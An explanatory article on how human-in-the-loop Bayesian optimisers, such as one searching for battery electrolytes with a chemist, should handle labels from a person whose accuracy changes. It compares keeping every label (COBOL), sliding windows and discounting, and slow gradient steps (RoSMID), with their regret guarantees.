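# Learning from a human labeller whose accuracy changes: keeping, forgetting and reweighting old labels

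## What it means for a labeller's accuracy to change

In human-in-the-loop optimisation, a program (the optimiser) searches for the best version of something, such as a recipe, a molecule or a piece of software, and learns partly from a person's judgements. The optimiser proposes a candidate, the person judges it, and the judgement helps determine what to try next. The person is called the labeller, or the expert if they have specialist knowledge, and each judgement is a label. Most of these methods assume that the labeller is equally reliable throughout, but people may get better with practice, or worse towards the end of a long day. In *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026) make the same criticism of a neighbouring field, in which software decides which cases to pass to a human expert. Researchers disagree about what an optimiser that already holds a few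 hundred labels should do with the early ones when the labeller's accuracy changes.

### A chemist and an optimiser

A chemist is helping an optimiser find a better electrolyte for lithium-ion batteries. The electrolyte is the liquid that carries lithium ions between the electrodes, and a battery charges faster when it conducts ions well. It consists of a salt in a blend of solvents. The salt concentration and the solvent proportions can both vary continuously, so there are infinitely many possible mixtures. The optimiser proposes one at a time, and the chemist answers "accept" (worth testing) or "reject". The laboratory then makes and measures the accepted mixtures. This example comes from Xu, Adachi and colleagues (2024), in *Principled Bayesian Optimisation in Collaboration with Human Experts*. They worked with four battery specialists but used functions fitted to published measurements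 instead of a real laboratory.

The optimiser has two sources of information, one much slower than the other. An objective evaluation measures the quantity to be improved. Xu and colleagues estimate that making and testing a prototype cell takes at least a week. Some tests take longer. A review, *Bayesian Optimization for Self-Driving Materials Laboratories* (2026), points out that a candidate may need extended cycling, in which the cell charges and discharges repeatedly, and that this rules out testing every candidate. A label query is one question put to the chemist, and an answer takes between a few seconds and several minutes. At two minutes each, 1,200 queries would fit into a forty-hour week. No chemist would agree to answer that many, so the number of label queries has to be limited too.

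Between measurements the optimiser relies on a surrogate model, which estimates the unknown function and gives a range of uncertainty at each point. A common choice is a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives a mean μ(x) and a standard deviation σ(x) for every mixture x. The range is then μ(x) ± β·σ(x), with β large enough that the true function very probably lies inside. The range is narrow near mixtures that the laboratory has measured and widens away from them. By convention the optimiser minimises a function f, so for the battery f is the negative conductivity. One standard rule is to test the mixture whose range extends lowest, which selects both mixtures that look good and mixtures about which little is known.

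The optimiser can fit a second surrogate model of the chemist's opinions to the labels. The ranges this model predicts narrow as labels accumulate and widen again if the optimiser discards labels, which is an important drawback of forgetting.

A whole search is usually judged by its regret, which measures how far its choices fall short of the best one. If x* is the best mixture, a test of mixture x has a shortfall of f(x) − f(x*). Cumulative regret is the sum of the shortfalls over all rounds, while simple regret is the shortfall of the best mixture found so far. Three tests that miss the best value by 5, 2 and 3 units have a cumulative regret of 10 and a simple regret of 2. A chemist who needs one good electrolyte should care mostly about simple regret. Cumulative regret is the better measure for a website that shows something to a visitor in every round, because every poor choice affects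 a visitor. If cumulative regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, the average shortfall per round shrinks towards zero.

### How likely is a given label?

To talk about changing accuracy one needs a model of how a label comes about. For simulated labellers Xu and colleagues use this one:

P(reject x) = S(a·ρ(f(x))), where S(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u))

S is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The function ρ rescales f linearly so that the best mixture gets −3 and the worst gets 3. The labeller's accuracy coefficient is a. A chemist with a = 1 rejects the best mixture with probability S(−3), about 5%. With a = 0 the probability is S(0), or 50%, and with a = −1 it is S(3), about 95%. The table gives the chance of rejection for the best mixture and two poorer ones.

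| Accuracy coefficient a | Best mixture (ρ = −3) | A quarter of the way to the worst (ρ = −1.5) | Halfway (ρ = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.2% | 5% | 50% |
| 1 | 5% | 18% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 18% | 32% | 50% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| −1 | 95% | 82% | 50% |

The values in the halfway column don't change because the model assumes every chemist is equally likely to accept or reject a mixture in the middle of the range. Suppose that the correct label is "accept" in the better half of the range and "reject" in the worse half. The chemist's accuracy, the probability that a label is correct, is then S(a·|ρ(f(x))|), so it depends on both the mixture and the chemist.

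A labeller's measured accuracy can therefore change even when the labeller does not. A chemist with a = 1 is right about 79% of the time on mixtures spread evenly over the range of quality, but about 95% of the time on mixtures close to the best. *An Adaptive Method for Weak Supervision with Drifting Data* (Mazzetto, Esfandiarpoor and colleagues, 2023) defines a labeller's accuracy at time t as the probability of a correct label on an item drawn from those that arrive at time t, so accuracy depends on the items as well as the labeller. One of the paper's examples is a crude rule that tells cats from dogs by whether the animal has a tail. The rule is useless while every animal has one, and it becomes informative as tailless dogs become more common.

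A single coefficient is also a simplification, because a real chemist could be right about solvents and wrong about salt. In the general form of the model, the probability of "reject" is S(g(x)), where g is the labeller's belief about the mixtures and can have any reasonably smooth shape.

Some optimisers ask for a comparison instead: which of these two mixtures is better? Cheng, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from Imperfect Human Feedback*, use the standard model for this. Each option x has a utility u(x), where high is good, and

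P(x preferred to x′) = σ(u(x) − u(x′))

Here σ is a function that rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half at zero. When σ is the sigmoid S, this is the Bradley–Terry model, the usual starting point for training language models on human preferences. In that model, the labeller prefers the better of two mixtures 73% of the time when they differ by 1 and 95% of the time when they differ by 3, and chooses each equally often when they are equally good. Multiplying the difference by a coefficient a would make the labeller sharper, noisier or perverse, depending on the value of a, as in the accept-or-reject model.

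The two models predict opposite changes in accuracy late in a search. As the optimiser closes in on the best region, both mixtures in a pair tend to be good, so the difference in utility shrinks and the labeller's choices become closer to random. Under the accept-or-reject model, the same labeller would look more accurate over the same period. A rise or fall in the share of correct labels is therefore weak evidence, on its own, that the labeller has changed.

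### Three changes that are easy to confuse

The labeller can become more or less noisy, which in the sigmoid model means that *a* changes but stays positive. If *a* falls from 2 to 0.5, say because the chemist is tired, the chance of wrongly rejecting a mixture a quarter of the way down the range rises from 5% to 32%. Labels from the tired period are still more likely to be right than wrong, but each one carries less information.

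The labeller can also become systematically wrong, or stop being so, in which case a changes sign. With a = −1, the chemist rejects that same good mixture 82% of the time, and collecting more labels only increases the optimiser's confidence in the wrong answer. This can happen without malice if the chemist relies on a plausible theory that fails for a new material. Xu and colleagues saw something similar when their experts' own picks for two unfamiliar classes of electrolyte did worse than random ones. If the chemist later drops the mistaken theory, the labels already collected under it remain misleading.

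The same error can act as noise on some of a labeller's comparisons and as systematic error on others. Cheng and colleagues model imperfection as an error c added to the difference in utility, so that the probability of preferring x to x′ becomes σ(u(x) − u(x′) + c). Suppose c = −1 and σ is the sigmoid. If x is better by 3 units, the labeller still prefers it 88% of the time, so the error only makes the labels noisier. If x is better by only half a unit, the labeller prefers it 38% of the time and so usually picks the worse option.

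The correct answer itself can also change. The laboratory might decide that the battery must work at −20 °C, which makes a different mixture the best one. The chemist is as skilled as before, and the old labels were right when the chemist gave them. *Right Now, Wrong Then* (Son, Bankes and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem for language models and calls it preference drift. In its version of the Bradley–Terry model, utility depends on time, so a response that people once preferred may no longer be the preferred one. *On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems* (Garivier and Moulines, 2008) treats a related problem without a human labeller, in which an algorithm repeatedly picks among options whose average payoffs jump at unknown moments. Because the best option can change, the paper redefines regret to compare the algorithm with whichever option is best at each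 step.

These changes can be hard to distinguish using the labels alone. Suppose the chemist rejects a mixture in March and accepts the same mixture in June. That could be noise, a corrected mistake or a new target. Measuring the mixture again would help. If the measured value has changed by more than the measurement error, the correct answer has changed. If it has not, the March labels need checking against measurements, because a noisy chemist would have been right more often than not, unlike a systematically wrong one. This takes many measurements of a week or more each, and the chemist was asked for labels to avoid them.

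If only the labeller's accuracy changes, the laboratory's old measurements stay valid but the labels are in doubt. If the correct answer changes, both the measurements and the labels go out of date.

Some researchers deliberately set aside the cause of the change. Mazzetto and colleagues list changed inputs, a tired human labeller and a change in the correct answer, and show that the same algorithm and analysis apply to all three. Mou and colleagues hold the task fixed and let only the expert vary. They don't assume that the change runs in one direction, and give the example of a radiologist whose accuracy falls over the morning and recovers after lunch.

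### Windows and discounts

A sliding window, one of two standard ways to forget, fits the model only to the most recent labels and drops the rest. *Closed-Form Predicate-Level Shapley Attribution for Sliding-Window Aggregates* (Khani and Assent, 2026) defines the two common versions. A count-based window of size N holds the N latest items, so each new item pushes out the oldest. A time-based window of length τ holds everything from the last τ units of time, so the number of items in it varies. If the chemist gives 40 labels on Monday and none for the next eight days, a 20-label window still holds the last 20 of them, but a seven-day window is empty.

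A third convention appears in the literature on repeated choice. Garivier and Moulines use a window that covers the last τ rounds, regardless of which options the algorithm chose, so the window may contain no data on an option that the algorithm has not tried recently.

Choosing the length of a window is difficult. A short window "repeatedly discards useful information" (*Fooling Algorithms in Non-Stationary Bandits using Belief Inertia*, 2025), while a long one can keep misleading observations from before a change. Lengthening the window reduces statistical error, which comes from having few labels, but can increase drift error, which comes from labels made under other conditions.

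Discounting reduces the influence of old labels more gradually, by multiplying a label's weight by a factor γ, a little below 1, for each step of the label's age. With γ = 0.95, the newest label has weight 1, the one before it 0.95, then 0.9025, and so on, never reaching zero. *Exponentially Weighted Moving Models* (2024) expresses the rate of forgetting as a half-life, −log 2/log γ, which is about 13.5 labels here.

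How many labels is that worth? There are two common answers, and they differ by a factor of almost two. The total weight of a long record is

1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ) = 1/0.05 = 20

so the whole history weighs as much as 20 fresh labels. *Adaptive Benign Overfitting (ABO)* (2026) uses this quantity under the name of effective memory length. The other answer starts from the precision of an average. If all labels were equally noisy and independent, the variance of their weighted average would be the variance of one label times Σw²/(Σw)², where w stands for the weights. The inverse of that fraction is the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted labels that would give the same precision. For discounting, Σw = 1/(1 − γ) and Σw² = 1/(1 − γ²), so

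effective sample size = (1 − γ²)/(1 − γ)² = (1 + γ)/(1 − γ) = 1.95/0.05 = 39

*Online Bootstrap Inference for the Trend of Nonstationary Time Series* (2026) gives the same formula in another notation.

The figure of 39 is the right one for comparing a discount with a window, because a window of 39 labels has the same precision as the discount and the same average label age, 19 steps. The discount, however, places about 13.5% of its weight on labels that the window would have dropped. Neither number accounts for drift error. The derivation assumes that the labels are equally noisy, which may not be true if the chemist is tiring or improving.

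### Three positions

Xu and colleagues' main method keeps every label and relies on the objective evaluations to limit the harm that bad ones can do. A second approach is to forget old data. Garivier and Moulines do this with a window or a discount that favours recent data, as do Son and colleagues, because older data may describe a situation that has passed. A third approach is to estimate how accurate the labeller is now. Mou and colleagues estimate this from the expert's recent record of right and wrong answers, and Mazzetto and colleagues from how often several labellers agree.

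## Keeping every label and letting trust adjust itself

The main argument for keeping every label is that an optimiser can tolerate some bad labels if laboratory measurements can override them. This does not require the chemist to be reliable. Xu and colleagues built the COBOL algorithm on this idea and presented it at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2024. COBOL never drops a label or reduces its weight, but it varies how often the labels influence which mixture the laboratory tests.

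### How the algorithm picks a mixture

COBOL uses two surrogate models. One is the Gaussian process for the objective f, which learns only from laboratory measurements. At a mixture x, its range runs from f₋(x) = μ(x) − β·σ(x) to f₊(x) = μ(x) + β·σ(x).

The other model describes the chemist's belief g, where S(g(x)) is the chance that the chemist rejects x. Xu and colleagues avoid a Gaussian process here, partly because accept-or-reject data leave its uncertainty without an exact formula. They use a likelihood-ratio confidence set instead, meaning the set of all beliefs that explain the labels nearly as well as the best one does. To build it, the algorithm considers every function g that stays within a smoothness limit B and computes its log-likelihood on the labels:

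ℓ(g) = Σ [y·g(x) − ln(1 + e^(g(x)))]

Here y is 1 for "reject" and 0 for "accept". The algorithm finds the function with the highest ℓ and keeps every function whose ℓ is within a set allowance of that maximum. The lowest and highest values these functions take at a mixture x are g₋(x) and g₊(x).

Suppose the chemist judges one mixture ten times and rejects it three times. The best fit is a 30% chance of rejection. With an illustrative allowance of 2, every chance between about 8% and 61% stays in the set. The theoretical allowance grows roughly with the square root of the number of labels, so forty labels with twelve rejections would have an allowance of about 4 and an interval from 13% to 52%.

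The sum gives every label the same weight, so a label from the first morning counts as much as the latest one. Shuffling the labels would not change the fit.

In each round the algorithm computes two candidates. The plain candidate x₀ is the mixture that an optimiser without a chemist would test, and the guided candidate x₁ also takes the labels into account:

x₀ minimises f₋(x)

x₁ minimises f₋(x) + λ·g₋(x)

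If mixture A has f₋ = −2.0 and g₋ = 1.5, and mixture B has f₋ = −1.8 and g₋ = −1, the plain rule selects A. With λ = 1, the guided rule scores A at −0.5 and B at −2.8, so it selects B, which the chemist would probably accept.

The weight λ starts at 1 and changes after each round by 0.02·g₋(x₁), without falling below zero. When g₋(x₁) is positive, even the most favourable reading of the labels predicts a rejection, so λ rises and pushes later candidates towards mixtures that the chemist likes. λ is the dual variable of constrained optimisation, a weight that increases while a solution violates a constraint. Here the constraint is that the chemist might accept the mixture.

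If the chemist wrongly rejects the best region, promising candidates look likely to be rejected and λ goes up, so λ does not measure the chemist's accuracy. *Unleashing LLMs in Bayesian Optimization* (2026) describes the method as modelling expert reliability, but this is only loosely true because the algorithm does not estimate the probability that a label is correct. A separate check on the guided candidate protects against bad advice.

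### The switch between the two candidates

The laboratory can test the guided candidate only if it meets two conditions:

f₋(x₁) ≤ the lowest value of f₊ over all mixtures

σ(x₀) ≤ η·σ(x₁), with η = 3

The first condition excludes candidates that the measurements have shown to be poor. Suppose the laboratory has tested several mixtures in the chemist's favourite region, and the range for the next one there, the guided candidate, runs from −0.8 to −0.2. If another mixture's range has an upper end of −1.0, its worst value is better than the guided candidate's best, and the algorithm drops the guided candidate.

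The second condition stops the search from staying in a region where uncertainty is already low. Each test near x₁ reduces σ(x₁), and once this falls below a third of σ(x₀), the algorithm switches to the plain candidate. If the measurement noise is as large as the initial uncertainty, the switch takes nine tests of one mixture, which reduce σ from 1 to 0.32. With the very small noise setting that Xu and colleagues use by default, it takes only one test.

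The trust weight η therefore sets how long the search can follow the chemist before it has to look elsewhere. η stays at 3, while the uncertainties on both sides of the inequality change with the measurements. *Probabilistic Numerics* (Adachi, 2025), the doctoral thesis that reprints the paper, describes the result as a trust level based on model uncertainty, where the search relies more on the model as the model's uncertainty falls.

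If the guided candidate fails either condition, the laboratory tests the plain candidate without asking the chemist. If it passes both, the algorithm compares the width of the interval for the chemist's belief, g₊(x₁) − g₋(x₁), with a threshold. When the width is above the threshold, the algorithm asks the chemist to label the guided candidate. If the chemist accepts it, the laboratory tests it. If the chemist rejects it, the algorithm records the label and computes new candidates without using a test. When the width is below the threshold, the laboratory tests the guided candidate without a query, because the chemist's answer would add little.

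Xu and colleagues give the default threshold as 0.1 in their main text and as 0.00001 in their list of settings. Near a 50% chance of rejection, a width of 0.1 corresponds to about 2.5 percentage points, which is already a demanding standard.

### No harm, even from an adversary

The no-harm guarantee limits cumulative regret after n laboratory tests to the order of γₙ·√n, whatever the labels are, where γₙ is the most information that n measurements could give about f. For very smooth functions, γₙ grows only as a power of ln n. The plain rule has a bound of the same order, so even deliberately misleading labels cannot worsen the guaranteed rate of convergence.

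The core of the proof has four steps. Assume that f lies inside its range for every mixture, and let x* be the best mixture.

1. The guided candidate's value f(x₁) is at most f₊(x₁), which equals f₋(x₁) + 2βσ(x₁).
2. The best value f(x*) is at least f₋(x₀), because x₀ has the lowest lower limit of all mixtures. The shortfall f(x₁) − f(x*) is therefore at most 2βσ(x₁) + f₋(x₁) − f₋(x₀).
3. By the first condition of the switch, f₋(x₁) is at most f₊(x₀), so the difference f₋(x₁) − f₋(x₀) is at most 2βσ(x₀).
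4. By the second condition, σ(x₀) is at most 3σ(x₁). The whole shortfall is then at most 2βσ(x₁) + 6βσ(x₁) = 8βσ(x₁).

For a test of the plain candidate, the corresponding limit is 2βσ(x₀). Every test reduces uncertainty around the mixture tested, so the sum of these σ values grows slowly, which bounds the regret.

None of these steps uses the chemist's belief g. The proof holds even if the guided candidate comes from a tired chemist, one who changes theory every day, or a coin toss, as long as the algorithm checks both conditions. The guarantee therefore holds however the labeller's accuracy changes. It would not hold if the correct answer changed, because the old measurements would then be out of date too.

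However, the theorem's guarantee is weaker than the name "no harm" suggests. For the same uncertainty, the worst-case limit on the shortfall is four times as large for a guided test as for a plain one. If the average regret shrinks like 1/√n, making up for that factor takes sixteen times as many tests. Real losses may be far smaller, but the rate alone is little reassurance to a chemist who has time for only forty week-long tests. The theorem also assumes fixed settings for the Gaussian process, whereas in the experiments the algorithm re-estimates some of them in every round.

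The theorem also doesn't guarantee that good advice will help. Xu and colleagues argue that a method may be unable to guarantee both faster convergence and protection against adversaries, since it gains speed by assuming that the advice is good. For experts who are known to be helpful, they offer a variant that searches only where the chemist might accept. Its regret bound improves roughly in proportion to the volume that this excludes. Adachi gives the example of advice that cuts the volume to a tenth, which could improve convergence by a factor of ten. That would be valuable in a short search, although it leaves the long-run rate unchanged.

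Xu and colleagues also describe an expert who can recognise a good region but cannot rank the mixtures inside it. Such an expert helps only until the search reaches that region. They think this is common, and that experts mostly help at the start. If they are right, that supports keeping old labels, because a late decline in accuracy would affect only labels that matter little. Keeping them is harder to justify when a chemist starts badly and improves, because the poor labels would come when advice matters most.

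### Handing the search over to the optimiser

The regret bound counts only laboratory tests, so it would be worthless if the chemist could reject every candidate forever and prevent any tests. The second guarantee, the handover guarantee, rules this out. It ensures that the number of label queries grows more slowly than the number of rounds T, so the share of rounds with a query shrinks towards zero. For the squared exponential kernel, a standard choice for very smooth functions, the bound on queries is of order (ln T)^(3(d+1)), where d is the number of quantities that define a mixture.

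The bound is informative only for very long searches. With d = 3 and T = 200, the expression comes to about 500 million before any constants, so it gives no useful limit for a search of 200 rounds. The proof also contains a constant proportional to 1/threshold⁴, so lowering the threshold from 0.1 to 0.00001 would multiply the bound by 10¹⁶. Only experiments can therefore show whether a real search stops making queries after a reasonable number.

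Xu and colleagues' proof of this guarantee assumes that the labeller stays the same. It treats all the labels as coming from a single fixed g to show that every function left in the confidence set must be close to the chemist's true belief at the labelled mixtures. It then shows that the interval narrows and that the algorithm must eventually stop asking for labels.

The limit on the number of queries can be proved without this assumption. The log-likelihood ℓ has one term per label, and each term has at least a minimum downward curvature, which depends on B, whether the label is "accept" or "reject". A function can therefore stay within the allowance only if it is close to the best fit at the labelled mixtures. The interval around the best fit narrows as labels accumulate, even if the chemist who gave them has changed, and the rest of the proof holds with different constants. The argument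 depends on labels accumulating, so it fails for an optimiser that keeps discarding them.

The interval is still correct only if the labeller's belief stays fixed. Suppose a chemist judges a good mixture twenty times under a mistaken theory, with an 82% chance of rejecting it each time, and then twenty times under a better theory, with an 18% chance. The best fit to all forty labels will be near 50%, which doesn't match the chemist's belief under either theory, but the interval still narrows around it.

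The algorithm may then stop querying the chemist too early. Once the interval at a mixture is narrow enough, the chemist gets no more queries about it, so a chemist who has since improved cannot correct earlier mistakes there. The laboratory measurements still limit the damage from bad labels, and the regret bound still holds, but the algorithm misses the good labels that the chemist could now give. This seems to be the main weakness of keeping every label when accuracy rises.

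### Other ways to limit bad advice

Some safeguard is necessary. *Bayesian Decision Making around Experts* (2025) reports simulations in which learning programs received data from two kinds of unreliable expert. The first, like a noisy labeller, sometimes gave the right answer and otherwise chose at random among the other options. At worst, this expert's data brought no improvement. The second, like a systematically wrong labeller, sometimes gave the right answer and otherwise gave one that would have been right in a different world. When the share of truthful answers was low, the learner did worse than it would have done with no expert.

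An alternative to COBOL's switch is to reduce the expert's influence on a timetable. Adachi's earlier method for working with battery experts does this, however good the advice turns out to be. *Human-in-the-Loop Meta Bayesian Optimization for Fusion Energy and Scientific Applications* (2026) does it too, by adding a term proportional to t² to the uncertainty of the expert's preferences, where t is the round number. All else being equal, that term is a hundred times as large in round 10 as in round 1, and in the long run the expert has no influence. This suits a chemist who tires, but if the chemist improves, it removes their influence just as their advice becomes worth having.

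*HapBO* (Giroux, Guay Hottin and Bonizzato, 2026) instead puts a fixed limit on the expert's influence. The method collects an expert's beliefs once, before the search, and converts them into a score π(x) between 0 and 1. It then multiplies the optimiser's own rating of each candidate by (1 − α) + α·π(x), where α is at most 0.9. The expert can therefore reduce a candidate's rating to no less than a tenth of its original value, so a candidate rated more than ten times as high as any other is still chosen even if the expert dislikes it. The paper proves that wrong beliefs worsen the bound on simple regret by at most a factor of ten, for one common way of rating candidates and with noise-free measurements.

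Giroux and colleagues' guarantee resembles Xu and colleagues' theorem in that both preserve the rate with a worse constant. However, a belief collected only once cannot reflect what the expert learns later. COBOL at least keeps collecting labels for part of the search, and it moves away from the chemist's region when measurements there are poor, regardless of the round number.

### Experiments with labellers who stay the same

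Xu and colleagues first tested the algorithm on the four-dimensional Ackley function, a standard test problem with many small dips around a single lowest point. They repeated every experiment ten times, starting each run with three random measurements and ten random labels. The simulated labellers followed the sigmoid model with accuracy coefficients of −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. At −2, the labeller rejects the best point 99.8% of the time.

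The search converged faster than the plain rule over about forty measurements with coefficients of 1 and 2, and the more accurate labeller helped more. It converged about as fast as the plain rule with coefficients of 0, −1 and −2. The number of label queries levelled off, which is better evidence for the handover than the theoretical bound. Changing η, the initial λ or the query threshold made little difference, mostly within the standard error, although starting with λ = 0 was worse than starting with 1 or 2.

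They then ran longer searches, of about 200 measurements, to look for hidden harm. With the coefficient at −2, they raised η from 3 to 5, 10 and 100, which lets the search follow a hostile labeller for longer. In every case the regret eventually reached the plain rule's level, and the curves for 10 and 100 were almost identical. This fits the theory, because the switch's first condition does not depend on η and keeps excluding regions with poor measurements.

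On five standard test functions, with a coefficient of 1, COBOL beat the plain rule, random search and a method that sampled directly from the labeller's beliefs. On the five-dimensional Michalewicz function, the number of queries had not levelled off by the end. Computing each candidate took around ten seconds on a laptop, which is negligible compared with a week-long laboratory experiment.

The four battery specialists, with postdoctoral-level knowledge, gave judgements on four design tasks. For the first, a standard electrolyte, they generally expected the best mixture to contain about 30% ethylene carbonate, a common solvent, with one mole of salt per litre. The second task replaced that solvent with methyl acetate, which none of them knew well. They reasoned from its molecular shape that the best salt concentration would be around 1.5 moles per litre, and the true figure was 1.35. On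 both tasks, COBOL did better than the plain rule and three rival methods for working with experts.

The experts' reasoning was less successful on the other two tasks. One involved a polymer containing ceramic particles. Most experts expected conductivity to rise steadily with the amount of ceramic and to peak at some intermediate particle size. Instead, it peaked at an intermediate amount of ceramic and rose steadily as the particles got smaller. The other task involved an ionic liquid, a salt that is itself liquid. The experts expected steady trends, but the data had peaks. COBOL gradually came to match the plain rule on these tasks, while two rivals that rely more heavily on the expert performed poorly. The third rival alternates between the expert's choice and the plain rule regardless of the results. It did as well as COBOL on the unfamiliar materials but made less use of the good advice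 on the familiar ones.

These results support the claim that COBOL can exploit good advice and withstand bad advice, though the sample was only four people and Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the data are noisy. The results do not test changing accuracy, because Xu and colleagues simulated the experts' answers during the searches. For each expert, they fitted the belief model to 50 random mixtures the expert had labelled before seeing any results, and used the best fit to answer queries. A simulated expert cannot tire or learn, so its accuracy on any given mixture stayed the same.

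In the polymer task, a real expert who saw conductivity fall as the ceramic content rose would probably have revised the theory within a few measurements, but the labels from before that point would have kept their full weight. Adachi describes the knowledge of working scientists as "fluid and evolving", and Xu and colleagues state that they assume fixed knowledge even though experts often learn as data come in. They briefly tried a window of five labels, which did not significantly improve performance, and they leave modelling how the expert learns to future work.

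## Learning slowly from a labeller who steadily improves

Cheng and colleagues model a labeller who compares two options in each round, following the pairwise model described earlier, and perceives the difference in utility more accurately over time. The optimiser has no laboratory measurements and learns only from these comparisons. The results favour keeping old labels, because an optimiser that uses every comparison, but moves only slightly in response to each, achieves the best growth rate of regret that any method can guarantee.

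### How fast the errors shrink

Let c again be the error that the labeller adds to the true difference in utility. Cheng and colleagues call the feedback ρ-imperfect if, in every round t,

|c| ≤ C·t^(ρ−1)

Here C is a constant, and ρ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how slowly the errors shrink. The limit never falls when ρ = 1, and it falls like 1/√t when ρ = 0.5. The error can take any value within the limit, and it can depend on the two options, their true utilities and everything that has happened so far.

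Adding up the limits over T rounds gives a total error of about C·T^ρ/ρ, which grows as T^ρ. The table uses C = 1 and T = 10,000.

| ρ | Limit in round 1 | Limit in round 100 | Limit in round 10,000 | T^ρ | Sum of all limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 100 | 199 |
| 0.75 | 1 | 0.32 | 0.1 | 1,000 | 1,333 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 |

The labeller's larger errors in the early rounds increase this total by only a constant factor and don't change its growth rate. If the labeller had been as accurate in every round as in the last one, the total would have been T·T^(ρ−1) = T^ρ. For ρ = 0.75, that is 1,000 instead of 1,333.

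Regret here is cumulative and counts both options in every comparison, even though comparing two poor mixtures on paper would take the chemist only a few minutes.

### Why no optimiser can beat the rate

Cheng and colleagues prove that for any learner there is a problem on which its regret is at least of order

d·max{√T, T^ρ}

where d is the number of quantities that define an option. This holds even if the learner knows ρ. The √T part comes from the ordinary randomness of the labeller's choices and would be there without any errors. When ρ is 0.5 or less, this part is the larger one, so a labeller whose errors shrink at least as fast as 1/√t does not worsen the rate at all.

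The T^ρ part comes from errors that hide the sign of the labeller's preference. For example, suppose a mixture has only one adjustable proportion x, between −½ and ½, and its utility is either 0.1·x or −0.1·x. The optimiser must find out which. Let T = 10,000, ρ = 0.75 and C = 1.

1. The utilities of two mixtures differ by at most 0.1.
2. The limit on the error is 0.1 in the last round and higher in all earlier rounds, so an error that exactly cancels the difference is always allowed.
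3. With that error, every choice is a fair coin toss, whichever utility function is the true one. Ten thousand coin tosses contain no information about the sign.
4. The best mixture has a utility of 0.05. Any mixture the optimiser picks has a utility of zero on average over the two possible functions, so it falls short by 0.05 on average. With one mixture counted per round, that comes to 500, which is half of T^ρ.

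In the full proof for linear utilities, each of the d coordinates of the preference is either C·T^(ρ−1) or −C·T^(ρ−1), and the regret is at least d·C·T^ρ/8. A similar construction covers utilities that curve down from a single peak. The growth rate in T seems better supported than the factor d, because the error in the proof hides one coordinate at a time, and a single error that hid all d together might have to be d times as large.

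No window or discount can improve on this rate in the worst case. The errors in the proof never exceed the limit for the last round, so the recent labels are no cleaner than the old ones. A window would keep only the latest few hundred of 10,000 coin tosses, and a discount would weight the tosses unequally.

The labeller in the proof does not improve. It counts as ρ-imperfect only because the definition sets a ceiling on the errors without requiring the early ones to be large. The theorem therefore shows that knowing the ceiling will fall does not help the learner in the worst case. It leaves open whether forgetting helps with a labeller whose first hundred labels are much worse than the rest.

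*Robust and Computationally Efficient Linear Contextual Bandits under Adversarial Corruption* (2026) gives d√T + d·C as the optimal regret when rewards are linear and an adversary can spread a total error of C over the rounds in any way. If C = T^ρ, this matches the bound from Cheng and colleagues. They say only that their result "hints" that an improving labeller is no easier to learn from than an adversary, because the two lines of work assume different utilities and different kinds of error.

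### Is the worst case a realistic labeller?

The errors in the proof depend on the true utilities, but they don't require an adversary. A person who could not perceive differences smaller than 0.1 would give the same coin-toss answers.

Suppose a novice is only noisy, and perceives every difference at half its true size. For two options that differ by 0.1, the novice picks the better one 51.2% of the time instead of 52.5%. The margin over 50% is half as large, so the optimiser needs about four times as many comparisons to detect it. This noise multiplies the number of labels needed by a constant, whereas the errors in the proof make the sign impossible to find with any number of labels. Cheng and colleagues' lower bound therefore applies to labellers with a bias or a threshold, and is too pessimistic for those who are only noisy.

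The loss in each round is also small. A shortfall of 0.05 is close to the limit of what the labeller in the example can perceive even at the end, and with ρ = 0.5 the shortfall would be 0.005. Such losses add up in cumulative regret but hardly matter for simple regret. The lower bound does not apply to COBOL, because the chemist's optimiser also has laboratory measurements, and sufficiently precise ones at the two ends of the range would reveal the sign.

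### Small steps instead of a window

Cheng and colleagues' algorithm, Robustified Stochastic Mirror Descent for Imperfect Dueling (RoSMID), is a form of gradient ascent. It looks for the direction in which utility rises and moves that way. Each round has four steps.

1. The algorithm draws a random direction and picks a neighbour of the current point in that direction. The neighbours get closer as the search goes on.
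2. The labeller compares the current point with the neighbour.
3. The algorithm converts the answer into an estimate of the gradient, the direction of steepest change. A single answer is a poor estimate because the direction was random, but the average over many directions is a good one.
4. The algorithm moves the current point a short way, using the step size η = √(ln T)/(d·T^m), where m is the larger of 0.5 and ρ.

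The point moves by at most about η·d times the distance to the neighbour. With T = 100,000, that is about 1.1% of the distance when ρ is 0.5 or less, and 0.06% when ρ = 0.75. Each answer from a less accurate labeller therefore has less influence. RoSMID never deletes an answer, since the current point results from all the steps so far, but later steps can undo the effect of an early mistake.

The step size η is a compromise between small steps, which make slow progress, and large steps, which follow the noise. Cheng and colleagues split the regret into a part proportional to 1/η for the slow progress, a part proportional to η for the noise, and a part caused by the labeller's errors. The last part is the hardest to bound. In their analysis, an error does more harm when the current point is far from the best one, and the regret limits how large that distance can be on average. They therefore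 start with a crude bound on the regret, use it to get a tighter bound on the harm, and use that to tighten the bound on the regret. Each pass halves the amount by which the exponent of T exceeds ρ. In the limit, the regret is of order d·T^ρ·√(ln T) for ρ of at least 0.5, which matches the lower bound apart from the logarithm.

This repeated tightening is the only part of the proof that needs the errors to shrink over time. Cheng and colleagues leave open whether any algorithm can achieve the same rate for such curved utilities when the errors are arbitrary. So the labeller's improvement may still help an optimiser, even though it does not lower the worst-case rate.

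The guarantee describes how fast regret grows, but it is too loose to be informative for searches of realistic length. The bound is 144·d·K·√(ln T)·T^ρ, where K depends on the problem. Even with K = 1, d = 5 and ρ = 0.75, the bound would exceed the largest possible regret until T reached about 300 trillion comparisons.

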